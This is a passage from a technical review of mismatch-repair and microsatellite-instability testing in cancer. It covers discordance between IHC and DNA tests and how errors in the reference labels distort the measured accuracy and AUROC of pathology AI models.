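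Marker panels and the rules for reading them differ between laboratories. Chen and colleagues compared each tumour with the patient's own normal tissue and counted a marker as unstable only if its length changed by at least three DNA bases. That rule may miss the small changes typical of tumours that have lost only MSH6. Of their 28 tumours with protein loss but no high instability, 11 had lost PMS2 alone and five had lost MSH6 alone. The Semmelweis laboratory used a similar set of markers but compared the tumours with a stable cell line instead of normal tissue, which may have caused PCR to miss some unstable tumours.

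Two DNA tests can also disagree. *Validation of Idylla MSI and BRAF genotype tests* (Jørgensen, Holm and colleagues, 2025) describes a Danish colorectal cancer that had lost MLH1 and PMS2. Five-marker PCR on frozen tissue found one unstable marker and classified the tumour as stable. The Idylla kit, which uses seven other markers, found six of them unstable in preserved tissue from the same patient.

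Treating MSI-L as positive would raise the number of conflicts in the Semmelweis results from 98 to 115. It would resolve 13 conflicts but create 30 new ones, because most of the MSI-L tumours had normal staining.

**Patchy loss** has a larger effect. Nádorvári and colleagues labelled a tumour dMMR if a protein was missing from more than 10% of its cells. They then divided the colorectal dMMR tumours into three groups:

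| Pattern of loss | Tumours | MSI-H by PCR |
|---|---|---|
| Complete loss of a usual pair (MLH1 and PMS2, or MSH2 and MSH6) | 75 | 47 (63%) |
| Complete loss in another pattern, such as one protein alone | 43 | 16 (37%) |
| Patchy loss, in 10% to 90% of tumour cells | 39 | 2 (5%) |

Relabelling the 39 patchy tumours as pMMR would reduce the conflicts from 98 to 63, or 11.6% of the 543. Also allowing for the pMMR tumours that never had PCR would lower the rate to about 8%.

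Zito Marino and colleagues ran both tests on an Italian series of 211 colorectal cancers, and the disagreement rate depends just as much on this choice. The same readings give conflicting results in 35 cancers (17%) if patchy staining counts as dMMR, but in only 10 (5%) if dMMR requires the complete loss of at least one protein.

Even so, patchy staining does not explain the whole Semmelweis result. PCR did not find high instability in 28 of the 75 tumours with complete loss of a usual pair, the least ambiguous IHC finding, compared with 2 of 15 in the Italian series. Low tumour content was not the reason either, since leaving out samples with under 20% tumour cells only lowered the colorectal disagreement rate from 18.0% to 17.4%. Nádorvári and colleagues suspect unidentified problems in how tissue was handled before testing. This is plausible because most of their samples came from other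 pathology departments, but they could not show it. The tests agreed much better elsewhere, so the Semmelweis rate probably reflects conditions at one referral centre more than IHC and PCR in general.

### Repeating the same test

Two tests can conflict just because one of them would give a different result if repeated. Jørgensen and colleagues tested 53 colorectal cancers from tissue blocks at least ten years old, deliberately including many tumours with microsatellite instability, and Idylla conflicted with IHC in four. When they repeated Idylla on those four, one tumour that had first shown no unstable markers was now MSI-H, in agreement with IHC and earlier PCR. The other three Idylla results did not change, and they still conflicted with IHC after the team stained those tumours again with a different machine and mostly different antibodies.

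One change in four is not an estimate of how often Idylla is inconsistent, because the team repeated the test only where it had reason to doubt the result. It would have missed an unstable result that happened to agree with IHC.

A DNA test can be very repeatable under good conditions. In *One-instrument, objective microsatellite instability analysis using high-resolution melt*, five laboratories tested the same samples from 30 patients, using a method that detects altered repeats from the way the copied DNA separates when heated. All five classified every sample correctly, 25 as stable and five as unstable. They also agreed on every individual marker when they used the patient's normal tissue for comparison. When they used a universal reference instead, two laboratories found a total of three unstable markers that the others did not, but no sample's label changed. However, only five samples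 were unstable, so the study provides little evidence about borderline tumours.

For IHC, repeatability depends mainly on the reader. *Mismatch Repair Deficiency as a Predictive and Prognostic Biomarker in Endometrial Cancer*, a review, reports that agreement between laboratories is usually high and attributes the less frequent disagreements over repair proteins to misreadings of PMS2 or MSH6. Second readings in the Italian series also changed very few results. The second pathologist at Caris resolved about half of the cases under review, but NGS had already called the reviewed cases into question. Readers can agree on nearly all tumours and still differ on many of those where IHC and NGS conflict.

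Disagreement can come from the tissue sampled rather than the test used. Chapusot and colleagues examined other areas of the eight tumours in which their tests had conflicted, and afterwards IHC and PCR agreed on all 100 cancers. Repeating the tests on the same piece of tissue would not have shown that sampling was the cause.

### Treatment response as an outside check

A test can give the same wrong result every time it is repeated, but the patient's response to immunotherapy provides evidence from outside the laboratory. If a tumour keeps growing during treatment with checkpoint inhibitors, there is reason to doubt a label of deficient mismatch repair, since these drugs rarely work when mismatch repair is intact.

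In France, Cohen and colleagues (2019) used both IHC and PCR to retest tumours from 38 patients with metastatic colorectal cancer, who had entered immunotherapy trials after local laboratories labelled their tumours dMMR or MSI. In five patients the cancer had progressed by the first assessment, six to eight weeks into treatment. The retests showed that three of those five had been misdiagnosed, one because a local laboratory misread the IHC and two because PCR results were misread (The ASCO Post, *Primary Resistance to Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Metastatic Colorectal Cancer*).

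The local label was therefore correct for 35 of 38 patients, a PPV of 92.1%. All three patients with a wrong label had resistant tumours, compared with two of the 35 with a correct one. A second group comprised 93 patients from six hospitals who had not received immunotherapy. Retesting overturned nine of their labels, for a PPV of 90.3%, and all nine tumours were negative on both tests. Both groups included only patients with positive labels, so neither can show how many unstable tumours the local laboratories missed.

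Retesting also found four tumours with the usual conflict, protein loss on IHC but stable microsatellites on PCR. The team then tested another marker, a long single-letter repeat in the gene HSP110. According to The ASCO Post, this marker was unstable in two of the three such tumours from the second group. The standard PCR panel had probably missed a real mismatch repair deficiency in those two.

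The CheckMate 8HW trial provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned patients to immunotherapy or chemotherapy. Patients qualified through a local test, and a central laboratory then repeated the testing with IHC and PCR. *Nivolumab (NIVO) plus ipilimumab (IPI) vs chemotherapy (chemo) as first-line (1L) treatment* (André, Lonardi and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 303 patients with no earlier treatment for metastatic disease. The central laboratory confirmed the deficiency in 255 patients and did not find it in 39. Neither central test gave a result for the other nine. Local testing therefore had a PPV of about 87% among the 294 patients with a central result.

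| Central result | Patients | Median progression-free survival, immunotherapy | Median progression-free survival, chemotherapy | Hazard ratio (95% interval for the 39; trial interval for the 255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dMMR or MSI-H | 255 | Not reached | 5.8 months | 0.21 (0.13–0.35) |
| pMMR or MSS | 39 | 1.9 months | 11.5 months | 1.56 (0.66–3.70) |

A hazard ratio below 1 means a lower rate of progression or death with immunotherapy. Only 12 of the 39 patients without confirmation received chemotherapy, too few to establish that immunotherapy was worse for them. But the two intervals do not overlap, and the patients whose label the central laboratory rejected plainly did not get the benefit that the others did. They also did better on chemotherapy than the confirmed group, as expected if their tumours could still repair DNA. For most of these patients, then, the central result was right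 and the local result was wrong.

In OncLive's interview *Accurate Diagnosis of dMMR/MSI-H Status Is Key*, the trial's lead investigator, Thierry André, explained why 15% of patients in the immunotherapy group lacked central confirmation. About 10% of the group were negative on both central tests, 3% had a negative result described as MSS or pMMR, and 2% had no material to test. S. Daniel Haldar and Scott Kopetz, two oncologists who commented on later results from the trial, called the discordance between local and central testing relatively high and a limitation of the study, according to ESMO's *A Combination of Nivolumab Plus Ipilimumab Prolongs PFS versus Nivolumab Alone* (2025).

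CheckMate 8HW and the French study mainly show local errors that a careful repeat would correct. None of this evidence shows whether IHC or a DNA test is right when the two conflict. In CheckMate 8HW, a positive result on either central test was enough to confirm a tumour, so a tumour on which the two central tests disagreed still counted as confirmed.

The evidence on genuine conflicts is thinner and mixed. In *The Role of MSI Testing Methodology and Its Heterogeneity*, Lebedeva, Taraskina and colleagues (2025) followed 30 Russian patients with colorectal cancer who received immunotherapy after a positive IHC or PCR result. Half of them responded. The response rate was almost the same (55% to 58%) whichever test defined a positive tumour, so no test was clearly better at predicting response. Five patients had IHC results that conflicted with PCR and NGS, and none of the four whose response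 the team could assess had a tumour that shrank enough to count as a response. If each had a 50% chance of responding, the overall rate in the study, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the four would respond.

Three of those five tumours were pMMR on IHC but unstable on the DNA tests. In a much larger study, patients with this combination who received immunotherapy fared about as well as patients with a deficiency on both IHC and NGS. Bou Farhat and colleagues tested 1,655 colorectal and endometrial cancers at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, using IHC and an NGS method that detects small insertions and deletions beside single-letter repeats. OncLive's *Discordant dMMR/IHC Status Correlates With Improved Treatment Outcomes* gives the immunotherapy results. Treatment continued to work for a median of 44.4 months in patients with normal IHC but a deficiency on NGS, against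 5.0 months in patients with normal results on both tests. Median survival had not yet been reached in the first group and was 14.9 months in the second.

These results suggest that NGS was usually right when it found a deficiency and IHC did not. They do not show that NGS is the better test overall, because the study's three groups did not include cases where IHC showed protein loss but NGS was normal.

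The proportion of patients IHC misses depends on the denominator. The abstract of *Benchmarking mismatch repair testing for patients with cancer receiving immunotherapy* (2024) reports that IHC missed 1% of patients with deficient colorectal cancer and 5% of those with deficient endometrial cancer. But OncLive reports a projection of 1,510 additional diagnoses among 151,030 new colorectal cancers a year, which is 1% of all colorectal cancers. If about 15% of those cancers are deficient, IHC would be missing roughly one deficient tumour in 15, rather than the one in 100 given in the abstract.

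Ali-Fehmi and colleagues compared the two kinds of conflict. Their hazard ratios are reversed, so a figure above 1 means longer survival for the first group named. Patients positive on both tests lived longer after starting immunotherapy than patients negative on both (1.82). Patients with protein loss but stable microsatellites did worse than those with normal staining but high instability (0.43). Taken at face value, the second ratio means that patients with protein loss died at more than twice the rate of the other group, which favours the DNA test. But the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.155), and the difference in overall survival was smaller and also not significant (0.73, P = 0.058).

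Among the colorectal, gastro-oesophageal, small bowel and endometrial cancers with normal staining but high instability, 55.4% had a harmful mutation in a repair gene or in POLE. A repair-gene mutation suggests that IHC missed a real deficiency, but a POLE mutation does not, so the combined percentage does not measure how often IHC was wrong.

Treatment response is an imperfect check on a label, partly because correctly labelled tumours often resist treatment. In the Dutch study, whole-genome sequencing confirmed instability in 108 patients, and the cancer progressed without any response in 25 of them (23%). In the Russian study, more than a third of the patients who tested positive on both IHC and PCR did not respond. One treatment failure is therefore weak evidence that a label is wrong. The French team had to retest its five resistant tumours to find out which labels were wrong, and two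 were correct.

A response also does not prove that mismatch repair has failed. Geurts and colleagues attribute the responses of the two Dutch patients with stable microsatellites to other effects of failed repair, mainly a large number of mutations, but a tumour can accumulate many mutations for other reasons, such as a fault in POLE. Sometimes, though, a response does reveal a bad sample. One Russian patient's tumour shrank although NGS had called the tissue stable. PCR and a blood test had both found instability, and the sample turned out to contain few tumour cells.

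Doctors also decide whom to treat partly based on test results. Patients who test negative seldom receive these drugs, so false positives are far easier to detect from outcome data than false negatives. Survival comparisons are also difficult to interpret because patients differ in disease stage and in the other treatments they receive. CheckMate 8HW addressed this problem by assigning treatment randomly, but no trial has randomized patients whose IHC and DNA results conflict.

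## How errors in the reference limit measured accuracy

Central retesting in the French study and in CheckMate 8HW confirmed 87% to 92% of the local laboratories' positive labels. If the retests were right, a flawless model would have classified the other 8% to 13% of those tumours as stable. A study that used the local labels as its reference would have counted each of these correct results as a missed case and measured the model's sensitivity at 87% to 92%.

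### Sensitivity and specificity against an imperfect reference

A short calculation extends this to any model whose errors are conditionally independent of the reference's. Among tumours with the same true status, such a model is equally likely to be wrong whether the label is right or wrong.

The tumours with a positive label are a mixture. The reference's PPV is the share that are truly unstable, and the model flags these at its true sensitivity. The rest are stable tumours with a wrong label, and the model flags these only as often as it flags any stable tumour, which is one minus its true specificity. Therefore:

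measured sensitivity = PPV × sensitivity + (1 − PPV) × (1 − specificity)

The same reasoning for tumours with a negative label gives:

measured specificity = NPV × specificity + (1 − NPV) × (1 − sensitivity)

Here PPV and NPV belong to the reference, while the sensitivity and specificity on the right are the model's true ones. If *p* is the prevalence, *a* the reference's sensitivity and *b* its specificity, then:

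PPV = *p* × *a* / [*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)]

NPV = (1 − *p*) × *b* / [(1 − *p*) × *b* + *p* × (1 − *a*)]

For a perfect model, the second term in each of the first two formulas is zero, so its measured sensitivity equals the reference's PPV and its measured specificity equals the reference's NPV.

*The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) derives equivalent formulas and shows that measured sensitivity is too low by (1 − PPV) × *J* and measured specificity by (1 − NPV) × *J*. *J* is Youden's index, the model's true sensitivity plus its true specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. Under conditional independence, label errors can only lower the measured sensitivity and specificity of a useful model, and they lower them most for the best models.

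This worked example uses 1,000 colorectal tumours, 15% of them unstable, and a reference with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 98%. The sensitivity and specificity are illustrative, not estimates for IHC or PCR.

| True status | Labelled unstable | Labelled stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 141 | 9 | 150 |
| Stable | 17 | 833 | 850 |
| Total | 158 | 842 | 1,000 |

A perfect model matches 141 of the 158 positive labels and 833 of the 842 negative ones, so its measured sensitivity is 89% and its measured specificity is 99%. A model with a true sensitivity of 96% and a true specificity of 90% would have measured values of about 87% and 89%.

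False positives in the reference lower the model's measured sensitivity, and false negatives in the reference lower its measured specificity. In the example, the perfect model's measured sensitivity was 89.2%. It would have risen only to 89.8% if the reference had found all 150 unstable tumours but still mislabelled 17 stable ones as unstable. It would have been 100% if the reference had mislabelled no stable tumours, even if it had still missed nine unstable ones.

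A model can score above 89% for sensitivity only by flagging some of the 17 stable tumours that the laboratory mislabelled. A useless model that flags every tumour scores 100%. This matters for rule-out tools because their developers choose a cut-off that gives a high measured sensitivity. To reach 95% in the example, a model that ranked every tumour correctly would have to flag about nine of the 17. Under conditional independence, it would then flag over half of all stable tumours, so its specificity would be below 50%.

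Saillard and colleagues set MSIntuit's cut-offs using 30 labels and a rule that allowed one miss. If three of those labels had been false positives, even a perfect model's cut-off would typically have fallen in the middle of the stable tumours' scores. There is no evidence that any of the 30 labels were wrong, so this is only one possible contribution to MSIntuit's specificity of 46%. Deepath-MSI reached 92% specificity at 95% sensitivity. If label errors were independent of the model's errors and chance played no part, that result would require at least 94% to 95% of its positive labels to be correct.

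### Why rare conditions suffer most

If only 5% of the 1,000 tumours are unstable, as in metastatic colorectal cancer, and the reference is as accurate as before, it correctly labels 47 of the 50 unstable tumours and mislabels 19 of the 950 stable ones. Only 47 of its 66 positive labels are correct, so a perfect model's measured sensitivity falls to 71%. Its measured specificity rises slightly, to 99.7%.

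The reference made fewer errors in total this time, 22 compared with 26, but false positives made up a much larger share of the positive labels. The number of false positives depends on the number of stable tumours, which hardly changed, while the number of true positives fell by two-thirds.

The 71% figure is probably too pessimistic for metastatic colorectal cancer. Many of the local labels in the retesting studies came from such patients, and retesting confirmed 87% to 92% of them. At 5% prevalence and a reference sensitivity of 94%, a PPV in that range requires a specificity of about 99.3% to 99.6%. One or two more wrong labels per hundred stable tumours are therefore enough to turn a modest bias into a severe one.

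Simulations show the same pattern. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, studied labels that a language model extracts from radiology reports. They scored a perfect diagnostic model on 10,000 simulated patients. At 10% prevalence, with labels that caught every case but had 90% specificity, the model's measured sensitivity was about 53%. (Their abstract attributes this figure to a label specificity of 95%, but that would give 69%.) At 90% prevalence, labels with 90% sensitivity instead lowered measured specificity to about 53%, while measured sensitivity stayed high.

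They also simulated a model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95%. At 10% prevalence, when label specificity was below 95%, the model's measured sensitivity was below its true value in all 5,000 trials. For a rare condition, removing false positive labels therefore improves measured sensitivity more than finding missed cases does.

Subtil and colleagues chose a weaker reference, with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a prevalence of 10%, all values typical of tests for infections such as chlamydia and tuberculosis. By their formulas, a new test that is truly 90% sensitive and 90% specific would appear to be 56% sensitive and 86% specific. It would therefore appear slightly less sensitive than the reference, even though it is far more sensitive.

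Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, points out that sensitivity and specificity are independent of prevalence, as textbooks usually treat them, only when the reference is error-free. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, likewise found that as prevalence rises, the error in measured sensitivity shrinks and the error in measured specificity grows. Reference errors also distort the estimate of prevalence. In the second example, the reference labels 6.6% of the tumours unstable, although the true figure is 5%.

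Errors in the reference can make measured accuracy vary with prevalence, which can be mistaken for a real difference between populations. Lu, Platt and Dendukuri (2025), in *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated 10,000 studies of 500 people each, with prevalence between 10% and 90%. With a perfect reference, measured accuracy had no relation to estimated prevalence. With a reference specificity of 95%, measured sensitivity rose with prevalence (correlation about 0.86) and measured specificity fell (correlation between −0.94 and −0.98).

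A pathology model that moved from a surgical cohort to a metastatic one could therefore lose many points of measured sensitivity while working as well as before, and readers might conclude that it had failed to generalize. But a link between prevalence and accuracy does not prove that label errors caused it. In other simulations, Lu and colleagues produced such a link even with a perfect reference, by making the condition hardest to detect in the patients most likely to have it.

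### The ceiling on AUROC

AUROC requires a slightly stronger assumption, because it uses the model's scores and not just its yes-or-no results. Within each true class, label errors must be unrelated to the score, so mislabelled stable tumours must have the same distribution of scores as correctly labelled stable tumours, and likewise for unstable tumours.

AUROC compares tumours in pairs, one labelled positive and one labelled negative. Either label may be wrong, so there are four kinds of pair. In the table, *A* is the model's true AUROC, and the shares come from the example with 15% prevalence.

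| Positive label | Negative label | Share of pairs | Chance that the "positive" tumour scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 88.3% | *A* |
| Wrong | Right | 10.6% | 0.5, because both tumours are stable |
| Right | Wrong | 1.0% | 0.5, because both tumours are unstable |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.1% | 1 − *A*, because the labels are reversed |

The first share is PPV × NPV and the last is (1 − PPV) × (1 − NPV). Weighting each chance by its share and adding them up gives:

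measured AUROC = 0.5 + (PPV + NPV − 1) × (*A* − 0.5)

In the example, PPV + NPV − 1 is 0.88, so a perfect model scores 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.5, or 0.94. Most of the loss comes from the second row of the table, where both tumours are stable and the model can rank them no better than chance.

The next table applies the formulas to the same reference at other prevalences. The 3% row matches Geurts and colleagues' estimate for all cancers. The 50% row represents a deliberately balanced test set.

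| Share of tumours unstable | Perfect model's measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 94% | 0.96 |
| 15% | 89% | 99% | 0.94 |
| 5% | 71% | 99.7% | 0.85 |
| 3% | 59% | 99.8% | 0.80 |

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015), a machine-learning paper on training models with faulty labels, proves the AUROC formula. In its notation, α and β are the shares of positive and negative labels that are wrong, which equal 1 − PPV and 1 − NPV. Because measured AUROC rises steadily with true AUROC, the better of two models still has the higher expected score on the same faulty labels, but the gap between them shrinks. Two models with true AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.99 would score about 0.914 and 0.932 in the 15% example, and 0.833 and 0.847 in the 5% example.

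Youden's index shrinks by the same factor, so it also preserves the models' ranking, but sensitivity alone does not. If two models have the same true sensitivity, the less specific one has the higher measured sensitivity because it flags more of the stable tumours mislabelled as unstable.

The assumption about label errors is easiest to defend when someone creates the errors on purpose. In *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022) flip labels at random to hide advertisers' private data, then use the formula to recover the true AUROC. They can do this because they set the flip rate. A hospital does not know how many of its labels are wrong, and those errors may not be random because laboratory errors have causes.

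A swapped sample tube is probably unrelated to how the tumour looks on the slide, but a sample with few tumour cells may cause errors in both the DNA test and the model. Subtil and colleagues show that correlation between these errors adds a further term to measured sensitivity and specificity. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) notes that shared errors can bias measured performance in either direction, so they can make a model look better than it is.

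A very high measured AUROC is therefore also evidence about the labels. *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Microsatellite Instability From Haematoxylin and Eosin-Stained Histopathology* (Kanani, Salot and Nagda, 2026) collected AUROCs from 51 studies of colorectal cancer, with a median of 0.895 and a maximum of 0.990. A score of 0.990 is impossible on average with the labels in the 15% example, because even a perfect model would need labels whose PPV and NPV add up to at least 1.98. Either the labels in that study were nearly flawless, or the model shared some of their errors, or the result was partly luck.

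### The 2019 simulation

McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, tested how much random label error it takes to distort a study. They came from Immunexpress, which developed a blood test for sepsis, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They simulated 100 truly positive and 100 truly negative patients and a test with known accuracy, then flipped 5% of the reference labels at random.

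| Measure | No label errors | 5% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.977 | 0.940 |
| Sensitivity | 97.0% | 92.9% |
| Specificity | 85.0% | 79.4% |

The formulas predict an AUROC of 0.929, a sensitivity of 92.9% and a specificity of 80.9%, all within the simulation's margins of error. When 10% of labels were wrong, a perfect test had an AUROC of only 0.90 (interval 0.86 to 0.94). McHugh and colleagues argue that a new test scoring 0.89 against such a reference would be statistically indistinguishable from a perfect test, and that its developers should say so.

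They also examined a requirement, set by a regulator or buyer, that a test have a sensitivity of 99%. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a perfect test would fail it with a probability above 99.999%. In practice, a study can show a sensitivity of 99% only against a nearly flawless reference.

The paper concludes that a reference error rate of 5% or more can lead to significant underestimates. That rule of thumb is reasonable for its main simulation, where half the patients had the condition, but 5% is not a safe limit elsewhere. In the two worked examples above, the reference mislabels only 2.6% and 2.2% of the tumours, yet a perfect model's measured sensitivity falls by 11 and 29 percentage points respectively.

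McHugh and colleagues found that when a condition is rare, measured accuracy falls unevenly as labelling errors increase. One of their simulated populations had 50 positive and 1,950 negative patients. By the formulas, mislabelling 1% of each group would cut a perfect test's measured sensitivity from 100% to 72%. Raising the error rate from 4% to 5% would cut it only from 38% to 33%. The first few errors cause most of the drop, so a laboratory that halves a high error rate may see little improvement.

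The team then used real data from a trial of the sepsis test in 447 intensive-care patients. Three experts had reviewed each patient's records to decide whether an infection had caused the illness. The experts and the hospital doctors all agreed on 290 patients, and in that group the test's AUROC was 0.887. McHugh and colleagues treated those 290 labels as correct and flipped some of them, at rates estimated from how often the experts disagreed about the other patients. They compared the results with the trial's findings in larger groups.

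| Patients | Estimated label errors | Predicted AUROC | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 with a majority diagnosis | 4.8% | 0.839 | 0.852 |
| All 447, each given a diagnosis | 7.5% | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| Patients with pneumonia or a similar infection | 14.4% | 0.679 | 0.67 |

The predictions are close, which suggests that label errors can explain the whole decline. But the blood test may also be less accurate in patients on whom the experts disagree, in which case some of the decline would be real. To check this, the researchers looked at 45 patients with pneumonia or a similar infection on whom the experts agreed. The AUROC was 0.87, almost the same as in the 290. But the interval ran from 0.71 to 1.00, so the check could easily have missed a real difference.

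### Small gains near the ceiling

Once a model comes close to the ceiling, most of its apparent mistakes are errors in the laboratory's labels. In the 15% example, a model with a true sensitivity of 97% and a true specificity of 98% would fail to flag about 21 of the 158 tumours labelled unstable. Only about four of these are unstable tumours that the model missed, and the other 17 or so are stable tumours that it classified correctly.

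Suppose a new version flags three more of the 158, raising measured sensitivity by two points. The model has improved if the three are among the four real misses, but has got worse if they are among the 17 mislabelled stable tumours. With independent errors, specificity would reveal the difference, because a model that flagged three more of those 17 would also flag about 150 more of the correctly labelled stable tumours. But if the new version reacts to whatever caused the laboratory's errors, it can flag the three without flagging those 150, and its two-by-two table would then be identical to that of a better model.

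A study outside pathology shows how a small gain can depend on the choice of labels. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an AI model. Measured against the labels in the public image collection, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the model to 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain (P = 0.002).

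A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing the original labels and found 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to classify. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could easily be chance (P = 0.178). Dropping almost half the images also makes any real gain harder to detect. The panel isn't clearly the better reference either, since its members often disagreed (kappa was 0.38 for the yes-or-no diagnosis). The study therefore doesn't settle how much the AI helped, although either set of labels alone would have seemed to.

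Comparing models from different studies is harder still, because each study scores its model against its own labels. In the review by Kanani and colleagues, foundation models, which developers first train on huge collections of unlabelled slides, had a median AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.879 for models built for a single task. The gap was not statistically significant (P = 0.124), and differences in label quality alone could produce a gap that large. A model with a true AUROC of 0.95 would score 0.897 against the reference in the 15% example. If that reference had a specificity of 99.5% instead of 98%, the same model would score 0.932.

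The studies in the review took their labels from IHC, PCR, NGS or a combination, and few reported how often those labels might be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* also gives variable reference standards as a reason not to compare published scores directly.

### Why a larger test set does not help

A confidence interval shows how much a result might vary if investigators had recruited different patients, but it doesn't account for errors in the labels. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for companies that submit diagnostic tests to the agency, distinguishes this statistical uncertainty from bias. Adding patients reduces the uncertainty but not the bias, and errors in the reference standard are one of the two sources of bias that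 prompted the guidance.

In the 15% example, the model with a true sensitivity of 96% and a true specificity of 90% has a measured sensitivity of about 87%, however large the test set is.

| Tumours in the test set | Labelled unstable | Approximate 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32 | 75% to 99% |
| 2,000 | 316 | 83% to 90% |
| 20,000 | 3,160 | 86% to 88% |

Only the smallest study has an interval that includes the true value of 96%. The largest study looks the most convincing, but its interval misses the true value by eight points. Large samples also make small differences between models statistically significant, whether those differences reflect the tumours or the errors in their labels. Pooling cohorts, as Echle and colleagues did, also narrows the interval but does not correct the label errors in any cohort.

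## What a model learns from wrong labels

The damage that wrong training labels do to a model depends on which tumours have them as well as on how many there are.

Some labelling errors are random, as when a clerk occasionally ticks the wrong box. Every tumour then has the same chance of a wrong label.

In other cases, the error rate depends on the true class. A PCR test may miss 6% of unstable tumours but mislabel only 2% of stable ones. Swapped sample tubes also cause class-dependent errors. Because most tumours are stable, another patient's result will usually be "stable", which is wrong for an unstable tumour and right only by chance for a stable one. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* simulated class-dependent errors by flipping 10% to 40% of positive training labels to negative, and negative labels to positive at a quarter of that rate.

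The error rate can also depend on the tumour's appearance. Rüschoff and colleagues describe a colorectal cancer with cells scattered in mucus that tested as stable until the laboratory isolated the tumour cells. If a laboratory regularly makes this mistake, its wrong labels will be concentrated in tumours with a feature that a model can detect on the slide.

### How random errors average out

Suppose 200 training tumours look alike and are all unstable, but random errors have given 20 of them a stable label. A network that cannot tell them apart must give them all the same score, *p*. Under binary cross-entropy, the total penalty is −180 × ln(*p*) − 20 × ln(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.9, the share labelled unstable. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model correctly classifies all 200 tumours as unstable, even though 10% of their training labels were wrong.

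Class-dependent errors can average out too, but they shift the scores. In a group of tumours that look alike, let *q* be the share that are truly unstable, and let *a* and *b* be the reference's sensitivity and specificity. The share labelled unstable is *a* × *q* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *q*). This rises with *q* as long as *a* + *b* is greater than 1, so the model still ranks the groups correctly. But if the reference found only 60% of unstable tumours, with a specificity of 98%, a group would have to be about 83% unstable before most of its tumours were labelled unstable. A cut-off of 0.5 would then be too high, and the developers would need more accurate labels to choose a better one.

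Averaging also requires enough similar tumours. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, the majority label among three similar tumours is wrong 2.8% of the time. If 40% are wrong, the majority label among three is wrong 35% of the time, and it takes about 100 similar tumours to reduce that to 2%.

No two tumours are identical, so a large network can learn to recognize individual slides and memorize their wrong labels. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, describes networks as learning real signals first and fitting the label errors later. A network that has fitted these errors appears accurate on its training data but performs worse on new patients.

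Investigators cannot tell whether a model has become more accurate than its training labels when the test labels contain the same errors. If 10% of the test labels are wrong at random, even a perfect model agrees with only 90% of them, so it appears no more accurate than the labels. Detecting the improvement requires test labels that are more accurate than the training labels.

### Systematic errors

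Suppose that 100 unstable tumours have cells scattered in mucus and that PCR has labelled 70 of them stable. The score with the lowest penalty is 0.3, so a model with a cut-off of 0.5 will classify all 100 as stable. Averaging the labels has increased the number of errors from 70 to 100, and adding more tumours labelled by the same laboratory would reinforce the error. A rule-out tool with a cut-off of 0.20 would still flag these tumours, but it would miss them too if PCR had mislabelled 85 of the 100.

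Systematic errors can also be specific to one hospital. Stains and scanners differ between hospitals, so a network may recognize where a slide came from. If one hospital's laboratory missed many unstable tumours, the model could learn to treat that hospital's staining as a sign of stability. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) describes a way to test for such shortcuts. Its training sets all have the same number of slides, but the label is correlated with the medical centre more strongly in each successive set. The test set has no such correlation, so any fall in performance reflects the model's reliance on the centre.

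### Experiments with wrong labels

In *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology*, Marini, Marchesin and colleagues (2025) randomly changed between 1% and 50% of the labels on 10,604 slides used to train slide-level models. The slides covered three tasks: recognizing coeliac disease (an immune disorder of the small intestine), classifying lung cancer and classifying colon tissue. The team trained three types of network on each version of the labels and tested them on slides with unaltered labels.

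The study reports F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV into one number with a maximum of 1. The ranges cover the three types of network.

| Training labels changed | Coeliac labels, F1 | Coeliac models, F1 | Colon labels, F1 | Colon models, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.900–0.914 | 1 | 0.773–0.831 |
| 10% | 0.909 | 0.893–0.906 | 0.898 | 0.774–0.833 |
| 20% | 0.804 | 0.869–0.879 | 0.814 | 0.754–0.829 |
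| 50% | 0.566 | 0.480–0.633 | 0.587 | 0.670–0.807 |

With 20% of the coeliac labels flipped, all three models had a higher F1 than the labels they were trained on, as the averaging argument predicts. The comparison is rough because the labels' F1 was measured on the training slides and the models' F1 on the test slides.

Flipping half of the coeliac labels made each one as likely to be wrong as right, and the models performed poorly. The best score, 0.633, is no better than calling every test slide normal, which would give about 0.65. The colon models' performance fell less, probably because they had more than four times as many training slides and because each slide could have several of five labels, so a change to one could leave the others correct.

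Marini and colleagues conclude that models tolerate about 10% wrong labels before performance drops. In the coeliac task, only 284 of the 1,499 training slides showed the disease, so flipping 10% of all labels would make about a third of the positive labels wrong. By comparison, retesting in the French study and CheckMate 8HW overturned only 8% to 13% of positive mismatch repair labels. A model trained on about 1,500 slides could probably tolerate those errors if they were random.

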